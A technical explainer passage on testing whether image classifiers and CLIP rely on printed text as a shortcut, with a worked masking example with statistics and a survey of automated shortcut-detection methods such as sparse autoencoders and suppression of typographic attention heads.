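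The series shows how accuracy changes as the package disappears. Only the comparison between the covered lettering and the control isolates the effect of the text, and only if the tape leaves the logo and pictures visible. Asking a few people to name the unwrapped objects also helps. If they can't tell a white bar of soap from a block of cheese in the photograph, the classifier's mistake is weak evidence of a shortcut.

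### An invented example with 200 photographs

Suppose a developer photographs 200 different packaged products and makes two copies of each picture, one with the text masked and one with a control mask. All the figures in this example are invented. The classifier is right for 182 of the control copies (91%) and 122 of the copies with the text masked (61%):

| | Right with text masked | Wrong with text masked | Total |
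|---|---|---|---|
| Right with control mask | 116 | 66 | 182 |
| Wrong with control mask | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The text effect is 91% − 61% = 30 points. It depends only on the pictures for which the two answers differ in correctness. Let b = 66 be the number that are right only with the control mask, c = 6 the number that are right only with the text masked, and n = 200 the number of pictures:

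text effect = (b − c) / n = 60 / 200 = 0.30

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(72 − 18) / 200 ≈ 0.037

The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with other products. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 23 to 37 points. Chance alone does not plausibly explain the effect. If the text made no difference, each of the 72 pictures would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, and a split as uneven as 66 to 6 would occur less than once in a trillion tests.

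This calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. Ten photographs of the same packet contain less information than photographs of ten different packets. If the 200 pictures showed only 20 products, ten times each, and results for the same product had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 13 to 47 points. Adding new products is therefore more useful than photographing the same ones from more angles.

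The developer also photographs each product unwrapped, and accuracy is 38%, 23 points lower than with the text masked. The developer can't attribute this further fall to text, because the masked copies already had no readable text. Unwrapping also removed the colours, pictures and shape of the package, made the object smaller in the frame and exposed a surface that may have been rare in the training images. Some of the unwrapped products may simply be hard to recognise. A little of the fall may still come from text, for instance if the mask missed some small print, but this comparison cannot isolate it.

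Testing the plain container would help divide the 23-point loss in accuracy. If accuracy there were 45%, 16 points would be attributed to the decoration and 7 to the container and the other changes. This division would still depend on the order in which the cues are removed. When two cues can replace each other, removing the first may not lower accuracy, and the whole loss then appears when the second is removed.

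### Searching for shortcuts nobody suspects

The steps above work best when the developer knows which text to test. Automated searches are meant to find candidates, as SpRAy did by sorting heatmaps into groups. Newer methods search the dataset, the classifier's errors or its internal features. Someone still has to test the candidates by editing images, because heatmaps can highlight text that the model does not use, and concept tests cover only concepts someone has already named.

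*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches the dataset for recurring visual patterns in the images of each class and separates those needed to recognise the class from those that merely accompany it. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

To decide whether a pattern is needed, the program hides it and measures how far CLIP's match between the image and the class name falls. It also measures how well the pattern alone matches the name. This method seems risky for text because CLIP can match the printed word "soap" with the class name "soap", so the program might classify the label as an essential part of soap. Choi and Lim compared their program with human annotations of objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, but these comparisons don't test for this problem.

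### Grouping a classifier's errors

Another approach is to look for groups of images on which the classifier does badly, often called error slices. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, defines an error attribute as a feature that, within a class, has a much higher error rate when present than when absent. In the invented packaging test, the classifier misclassified 62% of unwrapped products and 9% of packaged ones with a control mask, so "unwrapped" would be an error attribute.

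According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods cluster misclassified images by similarity, and then people or captioning software describe what each cluster has in common. HiBug2 first generates a list of visual attributes for the task, then searches for combinations of attributes whose images are often misclassified.

Descriptions can also mention what is missing. *CB-SLICE* (2026) examined pictures in which a network mistook land birds for waterbirds. The method listed "no forest" as part of the reason, along with the water behind the birds. For a text shortcut, the useful description might be "no label".

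However, searching through errors can find a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the test images. If all the soap in the test set is wrapped, there may be no errors to group. Choi and Lim criticize such methods for this, and Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, which uses a network's mistakes to learn which features are reliable. The method may treat a misleading feature as reliable if there are no counterexamples. They suggest also testing on a different dataset built for the same purpose, as medical researchers do with images from another hospital.

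A search could also group a network's failures together without revealing the missing feature that caused them. This could happen with the carton watermark, because ImageNet's validation photographs include many misclassified cartons but no cartons with the watermark.

Dammu and Shah's program flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the images in each test set as possible cases of a shortcut. Many of these images repeated the same few associations, such as tennis courts with racquets. Dammu and Shah did not measure how many of the flagged associations were real shortcuts.

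### Letting a language model suggest the cues

Language models can also propose cues. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a kerb with a bus. An object detector then ranked photographs of the object by how confidently it found each cue. The researchers asked a vision-language model whether the object was present in the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs for each cue, then kept the cue with the largest gap in accuracy between the two groups. Across 79 kinds of object, the average gap for three models was between 14.3 and 15.4 points.

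The largest of several measured gaps tends to overstate the true gap. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% with or without any cue. The gap between two random groups of 50 photographs has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 11 points by chance. Anyone using this method should measure the chosen gap again on new photographs.

Hosseini and colleagues present objects and backgrounds as cues, not printed text. A developer could add "price tag", "caption" and "brand name" to the list, but the detector would have to find them reliably.

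*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) goes further by having a program revise its own explanations of what a model relies on over several rounds. In tests on models made to rely on known features, the program described those features better than three simpler programs did, although weaker reliance was harder to find. The features concerned objects, their surroundings and people's characteristics, so this experiment does not measure how well the program detects reliance on text either.

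That gap is common. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) notes that tests of these searches mainly use simple cases such as Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the kind of bird, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. CB-SLICE used both and two other datasets. One of those contained handwritten digits, but the model's task was to recognise them, so they were not an accidental cue.

### Inspecting internal features

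The clearest results on text come from looking inside CLIP. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of simpler components:

activations ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that component in a particular image. Training forces most of the strengths to be 0, which tends to produce components that people can interpret. Dreyer and colleagues used 30,000 components, with at most 64 active for any image. Some responded to image captions, and others to watermarks or car logos.

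They then estimated how much each component raised the match between an image and a class name. If R is this contribution for one image, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for real images of the class, then:

z = (R − μ) / σ

The researchers looked at images that matched a class strongly but did not belong to it. They flagged components with z above 3, meaning that the component contributed to the match over 3 standard deviations more than its average for images of that class. In an invented example, a component for bold lettering contributes 0.02 on average to the match between soap photographs and "soap", with a standard deviation of 0.01. It contributes 0.06 to the match between a photograph of cheese and "soap", so z = (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 4, and a person would look at the component and the images that activate it.

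Dreyer and colleagues used a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs to confirm 232 groups of such mistakes. Of these, 21 involved printed text, 154 came from compound nouns or ambiguous words such as "crane", and 57 came from other misleading associations.

This shows that the search can find text shortcuts without anyone naming them first. But nobody knows how many there are in total, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 21. The search also covers only images that wrongly match a class, so it would not find a class that CLIP fails to recognise when its usual label is missing.

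*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find, without labelled images, the attention heads that carry text information. Dyslexify had already found such heads, but it needed labels. Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder-like network on the output of each head and gave each component a clarity score, the average similarity of the images that activate it. A component for lettering has low clarity because the images that activate it may have nothing else in common, whereas images that activate a component for cats look alike.

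They then suppressed the heads with unusually low clarity. The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models on ordinary images and on three collections of objects with false labels:

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Chosen by Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
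| Chosen by clarity, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The gains are good evidence that the method found heads that matter for text. Its advantage over Dyslexify is less certain. Dyslexify's published results, which used more data, were 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three collections, so the new method is clearly ahead on only one. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point on average but by 2.9 points for the largest model, more than the 1% limit stated in the paper's summary. Suppressing the heads only when they were unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

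The clarity score may miss some text shortcuts. It uses CLIP to measure how similar the images are, and CLIP can rate two images as similar because they contain the same word. A component that responds to one brand name might therefore have high clarity and go undetected.

Finding the heads also does not show which classes depend on text. A developer could suppress the heads, check which classes lose the most accuracy on ordinary images, and then test those classes with masks. The heads may also carry other information, so a loss of accuracy alone would not show that a class depends on text.

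Most of these searches still require people to judge thousands of components, and some researchers now give that job to a language model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for judging features found in chest radiographs. The model receives a row of images with the active areas marked and scores each feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly misleading). The prompt lists burned-in text among the misleading cues, which should help the model flag it. A human or model reviewer without this list might overlook the text.

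### Checking the search itself

Before relying on any of these searches, a developer can plant a text shortcut and check whether the search finds it. The developer adds a tag to a fifth of the images in one class in a copy of the training data, retrains the classifier and confirms with an insertion test that the classifier uses the tag. Someone who doesn't know about the tag then runs the search. Repeating this with rarer and smaller tags shows roughly what the search can miss. If the search misses a tag on a fifth of a class, its failure to find text in the original data is very weak evidence that there is none.
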